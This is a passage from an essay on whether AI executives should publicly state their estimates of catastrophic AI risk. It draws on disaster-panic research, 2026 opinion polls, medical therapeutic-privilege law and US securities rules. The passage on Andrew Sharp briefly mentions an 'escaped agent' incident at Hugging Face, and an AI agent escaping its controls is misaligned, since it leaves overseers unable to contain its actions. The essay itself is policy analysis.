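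The best counterexample is Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at this Pennsylvania power station lost its cooling, and part of the core melted. Two days later, Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, a group of about 3,500 people. A telephone survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that 144,000 people within 15 miles left, about forty times as many. They typically went about 100 miles. The sociologist Kai Erikson, who counted a wider area, put the total at around 200,000.

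So a warning can produce a much larger response than officials intended. But families packed their cars and went to stay with relatives, which isn't panic. Their response wasn't clearly irrational either, since a parent living seven miles from the reactor with a six-year-old could reasonably wonder why the warning stopped at five miles and preschool age.

The people who left the area around Three Mile Island had also heard conflicting accounts. On the first morning Lieutenant Governor William Scranton announced that everything was under control, but by the afternoon he was saying that the power company had misled him. On the Friday officials first told everyone within ten miles to stay indoors and then advised some of them to leave, and over the weekend there was talk of a hydrogen bubble that might explode. In the survey, most of those who left gave confusing information as one of their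 reasons. Much of that confusion began with reassurance, which counts against treating the accident as a warning against candour.

The third claim is that panic does more harm than ignorance. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the accident's main health effect was mental distress, most of it short-lived. At Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet authorities made the opposite mistake of warning people too late. They waited about 36 hours before evacuating the 49,000 people of Pripyat, next to the reactor, and many families farther away kept giving their children contaminated milk because nobody had told them to stop. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were children or teenagers in the affected areas at the time, a large share of them due to radioactive iodine. Chernobyl released vastly more radiation, so comparing the health effects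 of the two accidents isn't a fair test of the two policies, but Chernobyl does show the harm silence can do when the danger is real.

Overreacting to a danger can also kill people. Japanese officials attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture, mostly among old people, to the evacuation after the 2011 nuclear accident and the hardships that followed. Those deaths are a good argument against moving frail patients in a hurry, but a weaker one against making a statement about AI, because nobody would evacuate a hospital in response. If a chief executive put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the public overreacted, it would mostly do so by voting for rules that turned out to be too strict.

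### Officials who fear the public

In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Caron Chess asked why officials keep worrying about public panic when it is so rare. They argued that researchers had looked for panic in the wrong people, and that elites fear panic in others, cause it, and panic themselves. "Elite panic" has become the usual name for all three, especially officials' fear that the public will panic.

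New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is the standard example. Rumours spread of gangs and mass murder among the people sheltering in the Superdome. On 31 August, while people were still waiting on roofs, the mayor ordered some 1,500 police officers to stop search and rescue and go after looters. Six people turned out to have died in the Superdome, none of them murdered. In *Metaphors Matter* (2006), the disaster sociologist Kathleen Tierney and two colleagues argued that the image of a lawless city led officials to treat disaster victims as an enemy.

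Trump's 2020 excuse that he wanted to avoid panic fits poorly with his other public statements. In 2018 he had called a caravan of migrants an invasion, which someone whose priority was keeping people calm would be unlikely to do. He also had other reasons to avoid alarm in 2020, since he had an election coming and often boasted about the stock market. None of this proves that he wasn't worried about panic, but it suggests that his worry depended on his interests. He was similarly selective about AI this September, when he played down one danger and raised alarm about another in the same answer. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a reporter asked him on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, and he said that he had none and that his concern was about failing to "win AI".

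AI executives should also be asked whether they think warnings would make the public panic. A chief executive who tells Congress that China may win the AI race, or tells investors that AI will transform every job, is already trusting the public to cope with unsettling news.

### A slow danger with no exit

Disaster research can't settle whether warnings about AI would cause panic, though. It is mostly about floods, fires and explosions, which happen in a particular place over hours or days and which people can try to escape. If the worried executives are right, the danger from AI is spread over years, has no location, and can't be escaped. A stampede is close to impossible under Quarantelli's conditions, because there is no escape route for people to rush to before it closes. The finding that people rarely stampede is therefore very weak evidence about what a warning might do over months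 to the people who believe it.

The nearest thing to an experiment was a false alarm in Hawaii. On 13 January 2018 the emergency agency there sent a message to phones across the state saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to correct it. Many people thought they were about to die, and they had few places to go. Mostly they looked for information, took what shelter they could, and called their families. But Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver, two psychologists who studied Twitter posts from the time, found that anxious language rose throughout the alert and, among some users, stayed above its old level for days after the correction.

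Defenders of silence would do better to talk about distress, hopelessness and violence instead of panic. Any of these could do a society considerable harm without mass panic, so rebutting the panic myth doesn't rule them out.

### Experiments on frightening messages

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which remained the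 greater worry.

That supports the first claim in the argument for silence, since warnings do raise concern, but the study measured survey answers given shortly after participants read a few headlines. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, did a smaller, similar study in 2023 and found that after seeing a single news item about extinction from AI, more Americans and Dutch people named AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Neither study could show what people would do in the following year.

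Research on other subjects does measure how warnings affect behaviour. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers on fear appeals, such as graphic warnings about smoking, with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages had a modest positive effect on people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired, and the messages worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger. The result may not fully apply to warnings about AI, because one person can't prevent the construction of a superintelligence the way they can quit smoking.

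### After 110 million views

Jacob Coxon's resignation post, and Evan Hubinger's reply that extinction was more than 10% likely within a decade, tested whether warnings cause panic on a larger scale than a psychology experiment could. Axios wrote that an "online panic erupted" among the millions who read them. This was panic in the everyday sense, and it consisted of people posting online.

It is hard to say how far opinion moved because pollsters seldom asked the same question before and after. In a YouGov survey from October 2025, cited by SmarterArticles, 53% of 1,770 Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico in the week after Coxon's post. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. SmarterArticles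 adds these up to 63% and concludes that belief "rose on cue". But people can see a moderate risk without thinking the outcome likely. Counting only "significant" and "almost certain" gives 37%, which could be presented as a fall.

Polls that repeat a question are more informative. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. This is the closest to a clean before-and-after comparison, though the question was about daily life, not survival. Over a longer period, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest survey, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Much of the general unease came before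 September and had other causes. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, described concern rising among the young in August, particularly about jobs. This fits poorly with Huang's theory that talk of extinction is what discourages them.

There were some signs that public concern rose after the warnings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, reports growing concern in the United States, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar shift in Britain. Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The warnings seem to have made an already worried public somewhat more worried.

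The public wanted fairly moderate measures. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% chose stopping until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, even though most worried that it would act on its own to harm people. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, a concern that people in a panic would probably have overlooked.

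People's behavior changed less than their opinions. SmarterArticles, an anonymous blog, says that "nothing happened", and its most exact measure is a protest march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But the protest was on 28 February, more than six months before the warnings, so it can't show how people responded to them. The blog's other measure, a Gallup survey of Americans' worries that didn't include AI as a category, also came before the warnings, in March.

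On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar formally unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. They had announced it on 3 September, before Coxon resigned, so the warnings may have helped it along but didn't cause it. Sanders also called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that by early October, most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted new regulations and said the administration and Congress took the risks too lightly.

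Nobody seems to have recorded mass flight or hoarding. The closest case came from inside the industry. Coxon told the BBC that frightened colleagues were making contingency plans and that some had looked at property in the countryside. These people were building the technology, so their fear didn't depend on a viral post.

Three months is a short time, and polls showing a calm public don't guarantee that it will stay calm. The Argument, an American magazine that publishes its own polling, has pointed out that surveys didn't show how badly ending the constitutional right to abortion would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had ended it. If an AI system did something terrible, opinion might move much faster than it did in September, and people would want to know who had seen it coming and kept quiet.

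### The charge of irresponsibility

Several commentators thought the warnings were harmful whether or not anyone panicked. Albergotti (2026) argued in Semafor, in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, that blindly believing people who say AI could kill everyone means missing real risks, such as the damage AI may do to the economy and society as it changes how people work and communicate. Hoes and Gilardi tested this distraction complaint and didn't confirm it. The September polls don't support it either. Three weeks after Coxon's post, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

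Andrew Sharp (2026), who writes about technology and politics, called AI leaders' warnings "ridiculous and irresponsible" in *Some of All Fears*. He complained that they seize on every ominous incident and broadcast it without qualification to people too busy with jobs and families to check. He also thinks they have a poor record, because in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI considered GPT-2, a text generator that now looks feeble, too dangerous to release. He argues that their predictions assume humans will be powerless to intervene, even though designing a plague is very hard and nuclear launches need several people to agree.

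Some of this is good advice on how to give a warning. An executive who mentions an escaped agent should also say how much damage it did, which Sharp considers very limited in the Hugging Face case. But Sharp objects to what the AI leaders believe. He wants the public to treat them as fringe activists and stop deferring to them, which it can only do if it knows what they think. An executive who secretly agreed with Coxon and kept quiet to please Sharp would be withholding the best evidence for Sharp's case.

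Wennerberg (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, that the warnings are too calm to believe. Hubinger, Wennerberg writes, reported the possible end of humanity as though it were a "fun little factoid", when most people who believed such a thing would be beside themselves. Mileti and Sorensen's account of warnings makes this plausible, because people who hear an alarm look at how others are behaving before they decide whether to act. The calm tone hasn't made everyone doubt the AI leaders' sincerity, since about half of those polled for Politico thought they meant what they said, while 26% took the warnings for marketing. But an executive who speaks mildly to prevent panic risks the more common failure, in which people hear the warning and carry on as before.

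### Violence, hopelessness and distress

Violence is the most serious of the remaining harms. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices because of a threat from a man it linked to Stop AI, a protest group that said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document about the danger AI posed to humanity.

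Both incidents came before the September warnings, so those warnings didn't cause them, though earlier ones may have contributed. Disaster research doesn't rule out attacks, because it describes how most people behave, and one person can carry out an attack. If 50 million people saw Coxon's post and one in ten million was disposed to hurt somebody over it, there would be five attackers, even if the public as a whole behaved very well.

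The risk of panic or violence could override the duty to disclose only if the harm outweighed what disclosure might achieve. An executive who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is expecting, on average, 800 million deaths. If public knowledge cut that risk by even a millionth, it would save an average of 800 lives. An executive could deny that warnings would reduce the risk even that much, for instance by arguing that they speed up the AI race, but that is a different excuse. The threat of violence does justify guarding staff and keeping home addresses private. It is also a reason for executives to say clearly what people can do lawfully, and never to describe colleagues or rivals as murderers.

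Hopelessness is harder to measure. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Some of the 17% who told Politico's pollsters that destruction was almost certain may feel the same. But Theusch was mainly worried about self-driving trucks, and he might have felt just as helpless if no executive had ever mentioned extinction. About four in ten Americans in the Politico poll trusted neither party on AI, which is a more ordinary reason to feel that nothing can be done. Tannenbaum's results suggest that including a possible action in the warning would partly help. For example, "I think there's a one in ten chance that this kills us, and here is the law I'd like passed" gives listeners a proposal to support or oppose.

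Distress is probably the most widespread of the three, but there is little evidence about distress over AI in particular. Wennerberg describes Stop AI activists who lived in homeless shelters to devote themselves to the cause, and a movement full of infighting, but those are a few unusually committed people. Climate change is a better comparison because, like AI risk, it is slow and people can't escape it. In 2021 the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives, and 56% agreed humanity was doomed. Harm on that scale matters, even if the survey can't show how much of it came from warnings and how much from the weather. Distress was also greater among those who thought their governments were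 failing to act and felt betrayed by them. The survey can't show whether the distress or the feeling of betrayal came first, but it gives executives little reason to think people will feel better if they learn later that those in charge had been frightened all along.

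## The doctor's privilege to withhold bad news

An executive who keeps quiet to spare people distress is doing what doctors did for more than two thousand years. The Hippocratic writings advised physicians to reveal nothing about a patient's condition, because many patients had got worse after hearing the truth. In 1847 the American Medical Association told its members they had a "sacred duty" to avoid anything that might depress a patient's spirits. Doctors in many countries have since given up this practice. As this changed, courts and medical bodies worked out detailed rules on when a doctor may withhold a frightening fact for the patient's own good, and an executive who gives the same reason ought to be able to satisfy those rules.

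### How doctors changed their minds

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of 219 Chicago doctors, 90% of whom said they generally didn't tell patients that they had cancer. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* cites two earlier surveys with similar results. In 1953, 31% of 442 Philadelphia doctors said they always told patients the details of the diagnosis, and in 1960 only 16% of 5,000 doctors said they always did. When pollsters asked the public in 1948, 1955 and 1962 whether a doctor should tell a person who has cancer, only 60% to 64% gave a clear yes.

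In 1977 Novack, Plumer and colleagues gave Oken's questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell cancer patients their diagnosis (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979). Doctors who were embarrassed about keeping quiet may not have sent the form back. But even if all 435 who did not reply opposed telling, 37% of the staff would have favoured it, compared with about 10% of Oken's doctors.

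Both generations of doctors gave clinical experience as the main reason for their policy. Cancer had become somewhat more treatable in the meantime, so the news was less bleak, but Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors in both periods were relying on "emotion-laden personal conviction" and not on proper studies. The doctors of 1961 were sincere and saw patients every day, but they had probably never tested the belief that the truth would crush their patients. According to *Disclosing the Truth*, doctors in various countries still routinely withhold the diagnosis.

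The evidence on whether the truth harms patients is thin, despite the long argument over it. The AMA's ethics council reviewed the subject in 2006 and found that little was known about how much alarming medical news ultimately hurts people. Alexi Wright and colleagues (2008) later followed 332 Americans with advanced cancer until they died. The 37% who remembered discussing the end of life with a doctor weren't significantly more depressed or worried than the others, and they were less likely to spend their last week on a ventilator or in intensive care. Doctors may have chosen more resilient patients for these conversations, so the study can't show that the truth would have been harmless to the rest.

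Bad news can lead to suicide, though. Fang Fang and colleagues (2012) used Swedish records to study more than 500,000 people with a first diagnosis of cancer. About 30 of them died by suicide in the week after diagnosis, a rate about 12 times that of people without cancer. The harm that doctors feared is therefore real, but so rare that telling nobody would be a strange response to it.

### What the courts allow

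Under the doctrine of informed consent, a doctor in most countries needs a competent adult's agreement before treating them, and that agreement means little unless the patient knows enough to choose.

Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk, had spinal surgery for back pain in 1959. His surgeon, William Spence, told Canterbury's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and within hours he couldn't move his legs. Spence later testified that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. He hadn't mentioned this because it might put patients off surgery they needed, or upset them so much that the operation failed.

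In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington gave Canterbury a new trial. The judges held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. They made an exception for emergencies, when the patient can't consent and treatment can't wait. A second exception, called therapeutic privilege, applies when the information would make a patient too ill or distraught to decide rationally, or would cause psychological harm. The judges kept this privilege narrow because otherwise it "might devour the disclosure rule itself". Fear that a patient would refuse surgery didn't qualify, because patients have a right to refuse. Fear of psychological harm could have qualified, but Spence had no evidence that Canterbury was fragile, and even if he had been, Spence could have told Canterbury's mother.

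Nadine Montgomery's case, in Scotland, involved a larger risk. She was a little over five feet tall, diabetic, and expecting a big baby in 1999. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't tell her that diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck. McLellan thought that serious injury to the baby was very unlikely, and testified that if she mentioned the risk "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she believed was not in mothers' interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was short of oxygen for 12 minutes and developed cerebral palsy.

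In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court found for the patient. It allowed doctors to withhold information about a risk if disclosing it would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health", but not to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor thinks is unwise. The court also held that a risk's importance depends not only on its probability but also on what the patient stands to lose and what the alternatives are.

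Under these rulings and the professional guidance, a doctor may keep a risk from a competent patient only on these conditions:

- Hearing about the risk would itself cause serious harm. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, says this means more than upsetting the patient or leading them to refuse treatment.
- The doctor has reached this conclusion about the particular patient.
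- The doctor is not trying to prevent a refusal.
- The doctor keeps the patient's state under review, and tells them when they can cope with the news.

If the patient sues, the doctor has to produce the evidence that the privilege applies. The D.C. Circuit's reason was that usually only the doctor has any.

### Whether doctors should have the privilege at all

The AMA's members voted in June 2006 to stop accepting therapeutic privilege, as O'Reilly (2006) reported in *AMA: Doctors must tell patients the whole story*. The AMA's current guidance, *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022), calls it "ethically unacceptable" to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency when the patient can't decide. A doctor can still disclose bad news gradually, following "a definite plan". The 2006 report behind the guidance ruled out delaying disclosure to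 stop patients from refusing treatment or to keep them hopeful.

Cave (2017), in *The ill-informed*, argues that English law should abolish the exception too. No English court had ever accepted it as a defence, and the law on emergencies and mental incapacity already covers patients who can't make a decision. Cave also points out that barristers can't hide the risk of losing a case from a client who might have a breakdown, nor can professors conceal a disastrous mark from a student who is unwell. The privilege has rarely succeeded in court. It did in *Nishi v Hartwell*, a Hawaiian case in which doctors didn't warn a very frightened man with high blood pressure about the risks of a procedure that then paralysed him. Cave doubts that an English court would now excuse this, since the same reasoning would let doctors withhold worrying facts from anyone with a weak heart.

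Others would keep a narrow version of the privilege. *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception* (2018) accepts that it may be necessary in truly exceptional cases, provided the courts strictly limit it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin goes further and defends some lies to competent patients. *An “ethics of strangers”?* lists two examples from this side of the debate: delaying the truth until someone is readier to hear it, and sparing someone a harsh truth that could make no positive difference to them.

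### An executive who claims the privilege

Suppose Helen Tranter, the fictional chief executive who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 8%, says she is keeping her estimate to herself for the public's sake. She is entitled to be judged by the version of the rule that its defenders accept, not Cave's.

A doctor who withholds a risk is supposed to do so for the patient's benefit. Tranter's silence would spare some people worry, but it would also spare her company awkward questions from customers, employees and legislators. The company would benefit in this way even if the public would have stayed calm. Doctors had a milder version of this conflict of interest. *Talking to patients about cancer*, a 1996 editorial in the BMJ, remarked that what is comfortable for clinicians isn't necessarily what patients want.

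Canterbury could have refused surgery and put up with his back pain, and Montgomery could have had a caesarean. Nobody can opt out of Tranter's risk alone. A defender of silence could use this difference, because Dworkin's side would spare people a truth they can do nothing about. I think this is the best argument medicine offers a reticent executive. It might justify silence from an astronomer who privately knew that an unstoppable asteroid was coming. But Tranter's risk depends on what she and her competitors do next, and people who can't refuse it individually can still refuse it together by voting for a law. Tranter also carries on if nobody consents, whereas a surgeon would have to stop.

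An AI executive might instead invoke the emergency exception, arguing that her rivals are racing and there is no time to consult everybody. But that exception is for patients who can't make a decision, for instance because they are unconscious, and the public can make one.

Distress bad enough to make people ill would count as harm under the General Medical Council's standard, and some listeners might suffer it. A general rise in worry wouldn't count, nor would the prospect that frightened voters will demand a pause that Tranter considers foolish. McLellan withheld the risk for almost exactly that reason, since she knew what her patients would choose and thought it was bad for them.

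Jensen Huang's concern that predictions of doom will put young people off college is harder to dismiss. Psychiatrists have a similar worry about telling young people that they are at risk of psychosis, because some of them will never develop it. *A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis* quotes the fear that such people might lose motivation for a future that "threatens to be taken away by" illness. The information itself would then harm people who never become ill. But the same article argues for tight limits on the privilege, partly because a clinician may know a patient's medical interests without knowing much about their life and values. Huang, who thinks the warnings are wrong, can say so, but Tranter thinks they are right. If she kept quiet, students would choose a degree, a career and perhaps whether to have children without information that she would want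 in their place.

She also can't judge the harm person by person. In *AB v Leeds Teaching Hospitals*, parents sued because hospitals had kept tissue from their dead children without consent. The hospitals argued that telling the parents could have caused psychiatric harm. Cave reports that the judge rejected this argument because nobody seemed to have weighed the matter case by case. Tranter would be making the same blanket judgment about eight billion people, nearly all of them strangers. *An "ethics of strangers"?* calls it an "educated guess" when a doctor withholds the truth from a patient they don't know. Even doctors who know their patients guess badly. In the survey behind *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 21% of doctors thought their patients wanted to hear only about curable conditions, but fewer than 6% of patients said they did.

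Some listeners will be fragile. A few readers of drug leaflets are anxious too, but drug companies still list the side effects.

Doctors also have conflicts of interest, as when a surgeon earns more by operating, but Tranter's is much larger because most of her wealth is in shares of the company whose dangers she would be describing. The doctors in the Oken and Novack surveys stood to gain or lose little money by telling patients the truth, and they still mistook their own convictions for experience. Tranter has even less reason than they did to trust her feeling that the public couldn't cope.

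Nobody reviews Tranter's decision. A doctor who delays bad news can consult colleagues or an ethics committee, and may have to justify the delay to a jury. Tranter's board could ask questions, but it has the same stake in the answer as she does. She could partly make up for this by writing down her estimate and her reason for withholding it, giving both to an outside body, and agreeing on a date to review them. The review should consider whether the public's condition, like a patient's, has changed. Most Americans in the September Quinnipiac poll were already worried about human survival, so they had heard the bad news in some form.

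Tranter could reply that she isn't anyone's doctor. The public never hired her, and she lacks the relationship of trust that gives doctors their strict duties. That is a fair objection to holding her to every medical rule, but the privilege to withhold bad news exists only because of that relationship, so she can't claim it.

### Timing, manner and the right not to know

The comparison with medicine better supports an executive who wants to choose when to speak. The AMA doesn't expect doctors to tell patients everything at once, so Tranter could decline to discuss extinction at a school prize-giving, or wait two weeks until she can publish her estimate and reasoning together. She should set the date in advance, as a doctor would.

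The UK Supreme Court said that a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty to inform a patient by "bombarding the patient with technical information". An executive who answers a question about extinction by handing over a 200-page safety report does roughly the same thing. The court also criticised the older view that a doctor need only answer specific questions, because the patients who know least about the risks are the least able to ask about them. By the same reasoning, an executive can't excuse silence by saying that nobody raised the subject.

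Doctors have even less room to withhold bad news when a patient asks for it. *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent*, a 2026 proposal to write therapeutic privilege into Chinese law, would never let doctors completely conceal a diagnosis from a patient who asks. Ordinary people seem to set a similar limit. In *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, many respondents accepted partial disclosure in some cases, but very few would support a doctor's outright lie.

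Patients also have a right not to know. Both the AMA and the UK Supreme Court accept that a patient can ask not to be told the risks. The AMA adds that doctors should ask about this before the information comes in, when the question won't lead the patient to guess what it is. Someone who doesn't want to hear Tranter's 8% has the same right. Tranter shouldn't press it on an anxious relative, and an interviewer could reasonably warn the audience that the question is coming. But the right belongs to the listener, so Tranter can't exercise it for them by saying nothing.

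The right not to know is also weaker when the danger is shared. A patient who refuses to hear about the risks of an operation endangers only themselves, but voters who refuse to hear about the risks of AI help decide what happens to everyone else. Medicine partly addresses this problem by letting patients who can't face the details name a relative to hear them instead. Citizens who would rather not think about extinction have elected representatives, who can't reasonably claim the same right.

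## What securities law forbids, allows and requires

An executive who would rather not discuss catastrophic risk can always say that her lawyers won't allow it. They may have told her that the company is about to sell shares and the law limits publicity before a sale, that investors could sue over a careless statement, or that the law already sets out what a company must tell investors, so nobody should improvise. Only the limit on publicity comes close to a ban on talking, and it is temporary. American rules matter most because Anthropic has just sold shares to the American public and OpenAI plans to do the same.

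### Talking before a share sale

Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, after the crash of 1929, partly to stop companies from building demand for shares before buyers had reliable information. Section 5 of the Act forbids a company to offer shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, whose main part is the prospectus. The SEC reads "offer" very broadly, and since the 1950s it has counted publicity that builds interest in a coming sale, even if nobody mentions the shares. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping" and the weeks when a company limits what it says to avoid one the "quiet period". After a breach, the SEC may delay the sale, and buyers may have a year to demand their money back.

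Several technology companies have got into trouble this way. In 2004 the SEC delayed Salesforce's offering after The New York Times ran a profile of its chief executive, Marc Benioff. Google's founders gave an interview to Playboy that year, and Google had to reprint it in the prospectus. In 2011 Groupon's chairman, Eric Lefkofsky, told Bloomberg that the company would be "wildly profitable", and Groupon had to tell investors to disregard the remark. In each case the SEC was worried about publicity that might help to sell shares, and none of these people had been warning the public about their own product.

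The SEC also publishes safe harbors, which are conditions under which it won't treat a statement as an illegal offer. These matter most to an executive whose company isn't yet public:

- Rule 135 covers a bare notice that a company plans an offering. Anthropic (2026) used it on 1 June to announce that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and added that the notice was not an offer to sell.
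- Rule 163A covers anything a company says more than 30 days before it files publicly, provided that the statement doesn't mention the offering and the company tries to stop it from spreading further during those 30 days.
- Rule 169 lets a company carry on releasing the factual information it regularly gives to customers and suppliers. It leaves out forward-looking statements. Rule 168 does cover them, but only for companies that already report to the SEC.
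- Rule 163B lets a company sound out large institutional investors in private, before or after it files.

The head of a private company who says "I put extinction at 15%" can rely on Rule 163A if she says it more than 30 days before the company files to go public. After that, no safe harbor covers a public statement. Under Rule 163B she could still give fund managers her estimate privately, while telling everyone else that her lawyers had forbidden her to discuss it.

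A statement made outside a safe harbor isn't automatically illegal. The SEC would ask whether it was really an offer, and a warning that the company's product may kill people would be an unusual way to sell shares. It could still count as one, because a terrifying technology also sounds valuable. The people who thought Jacob Coxon's resignation was a stunt reasoned this way, and an SEC official might agree with them. In guidance from 1971, the SEC told companies preparing an offering to keep answering legitimate factual questions but to avoid forecasts, and a cautious lawyer could count 15% as a forecast. That is a decent reason for an executive to hold a statement back for a few weeks. It limits when her duty to disclose applies, and she can say so openly: "We have a share sale under way, and I'll answer that when it's over."

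Anthropic's conduct in 2026 suggests how freely executives can speak under the rules. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that Amodei answered critics on social media in mid-August, while the draft was pending, and called for a central regulator for AI companies. Evan Hubinger's post and Amodei's essay on slowing down both appeared more than 40 days before the public filing of 26 October, so Rule 163A may well have covered them. But on 29 September, 27 days before the filing, Amodei took reporters' questions at the White House beside Donald Trump and Mark Zuckerberg.

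City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that an Anthropic spokesperson also offered reassurance in September, saying the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company's lawyers may have toned down other statements before their release. But a company that praises its safeguards while preparing to sell shares can't use the quiet period as an excuse for refusing to answer questions about how they might fail.

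The quiet period also ends: companies usually stay cautious for 25 days after their shares begin trading, while dealers still have to hand out the prospectus. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so its period lasts until mid-December. Public companies also customarily observe "quiet periods" before their quarterly results, but no statute requires them.

### What investors can sue over

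Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, forbids anyone from making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It also forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact. A fact is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know it. The rule also applies to private companies that raise money from investors. An investor who sues has to prove, among other things, that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless, and that the deception caused a loss.

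In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its magnitude. An executive's p(doom) matters to investors mainly because of what tends to go with it, such as smaller disasters, lawsuits, the laws a frightened Congress might pass, and the possibility that an executive who believes it will one day stop selling the product. A 15% chance of extinction seems highly material in itself, since it takes 15% off the expected value of an AI share, but it does the same to government bonds and so gives investors no reason to choose one over the other.

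Saying nothing is legally much safer than telling a half-truth. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and it didn't tell investors that new international limits on sulphur in shipping fuel could hurt that business. When it announced in 2018 that customers were giving up storage space, its shares fell by about 41%. Investors sued, but in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission doesn't breach the part of Rule 10b-5 they relied on, even if another rule required the disclosure. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert. An executive who never mentions catastrophe is making a pure omission.

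Section 11 of the Securities Act sets a different rule for registration statements. Buyers can sue over an untrue statement, a misleading omission, or the omission of a material fact that the rules required, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and the executives who sign can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably. This partly explains why lawyers review every word of a prospectus.

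The most important case for a frank executive is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, left investors two ways to sue. They can sue if the speaker doesn't hold the stated opinion, because she has then misstated a fact about her beliefs. They can also sue if the opinion is sincere but the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that would surprise a reasonable investor. Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

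*Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but several appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5. That reasoning makes an honest p(doom) one of the safer things an executive can say. Nobody can check the figure, which is a serious weakness in a forecast but also makes it very hard for a plaintiff to prove the figure wrong. The plaintiff would have to show that the executive didn't believe it or was hiding something that pointed the other way.

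Lawyers who advise silence sometimes cite a gap in another protection. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful cautions, but it excluded initial public offerings and companies that don't yet report to the SEC. The gap matters mainly for forecasts of revenue and profit, the kind of statement Congress had in mind. The statute defines forward-looking statements as financial projections, management's plans and similar things, so the safe harbor may not cover statements about catastrophic risk even for companies that qualify.

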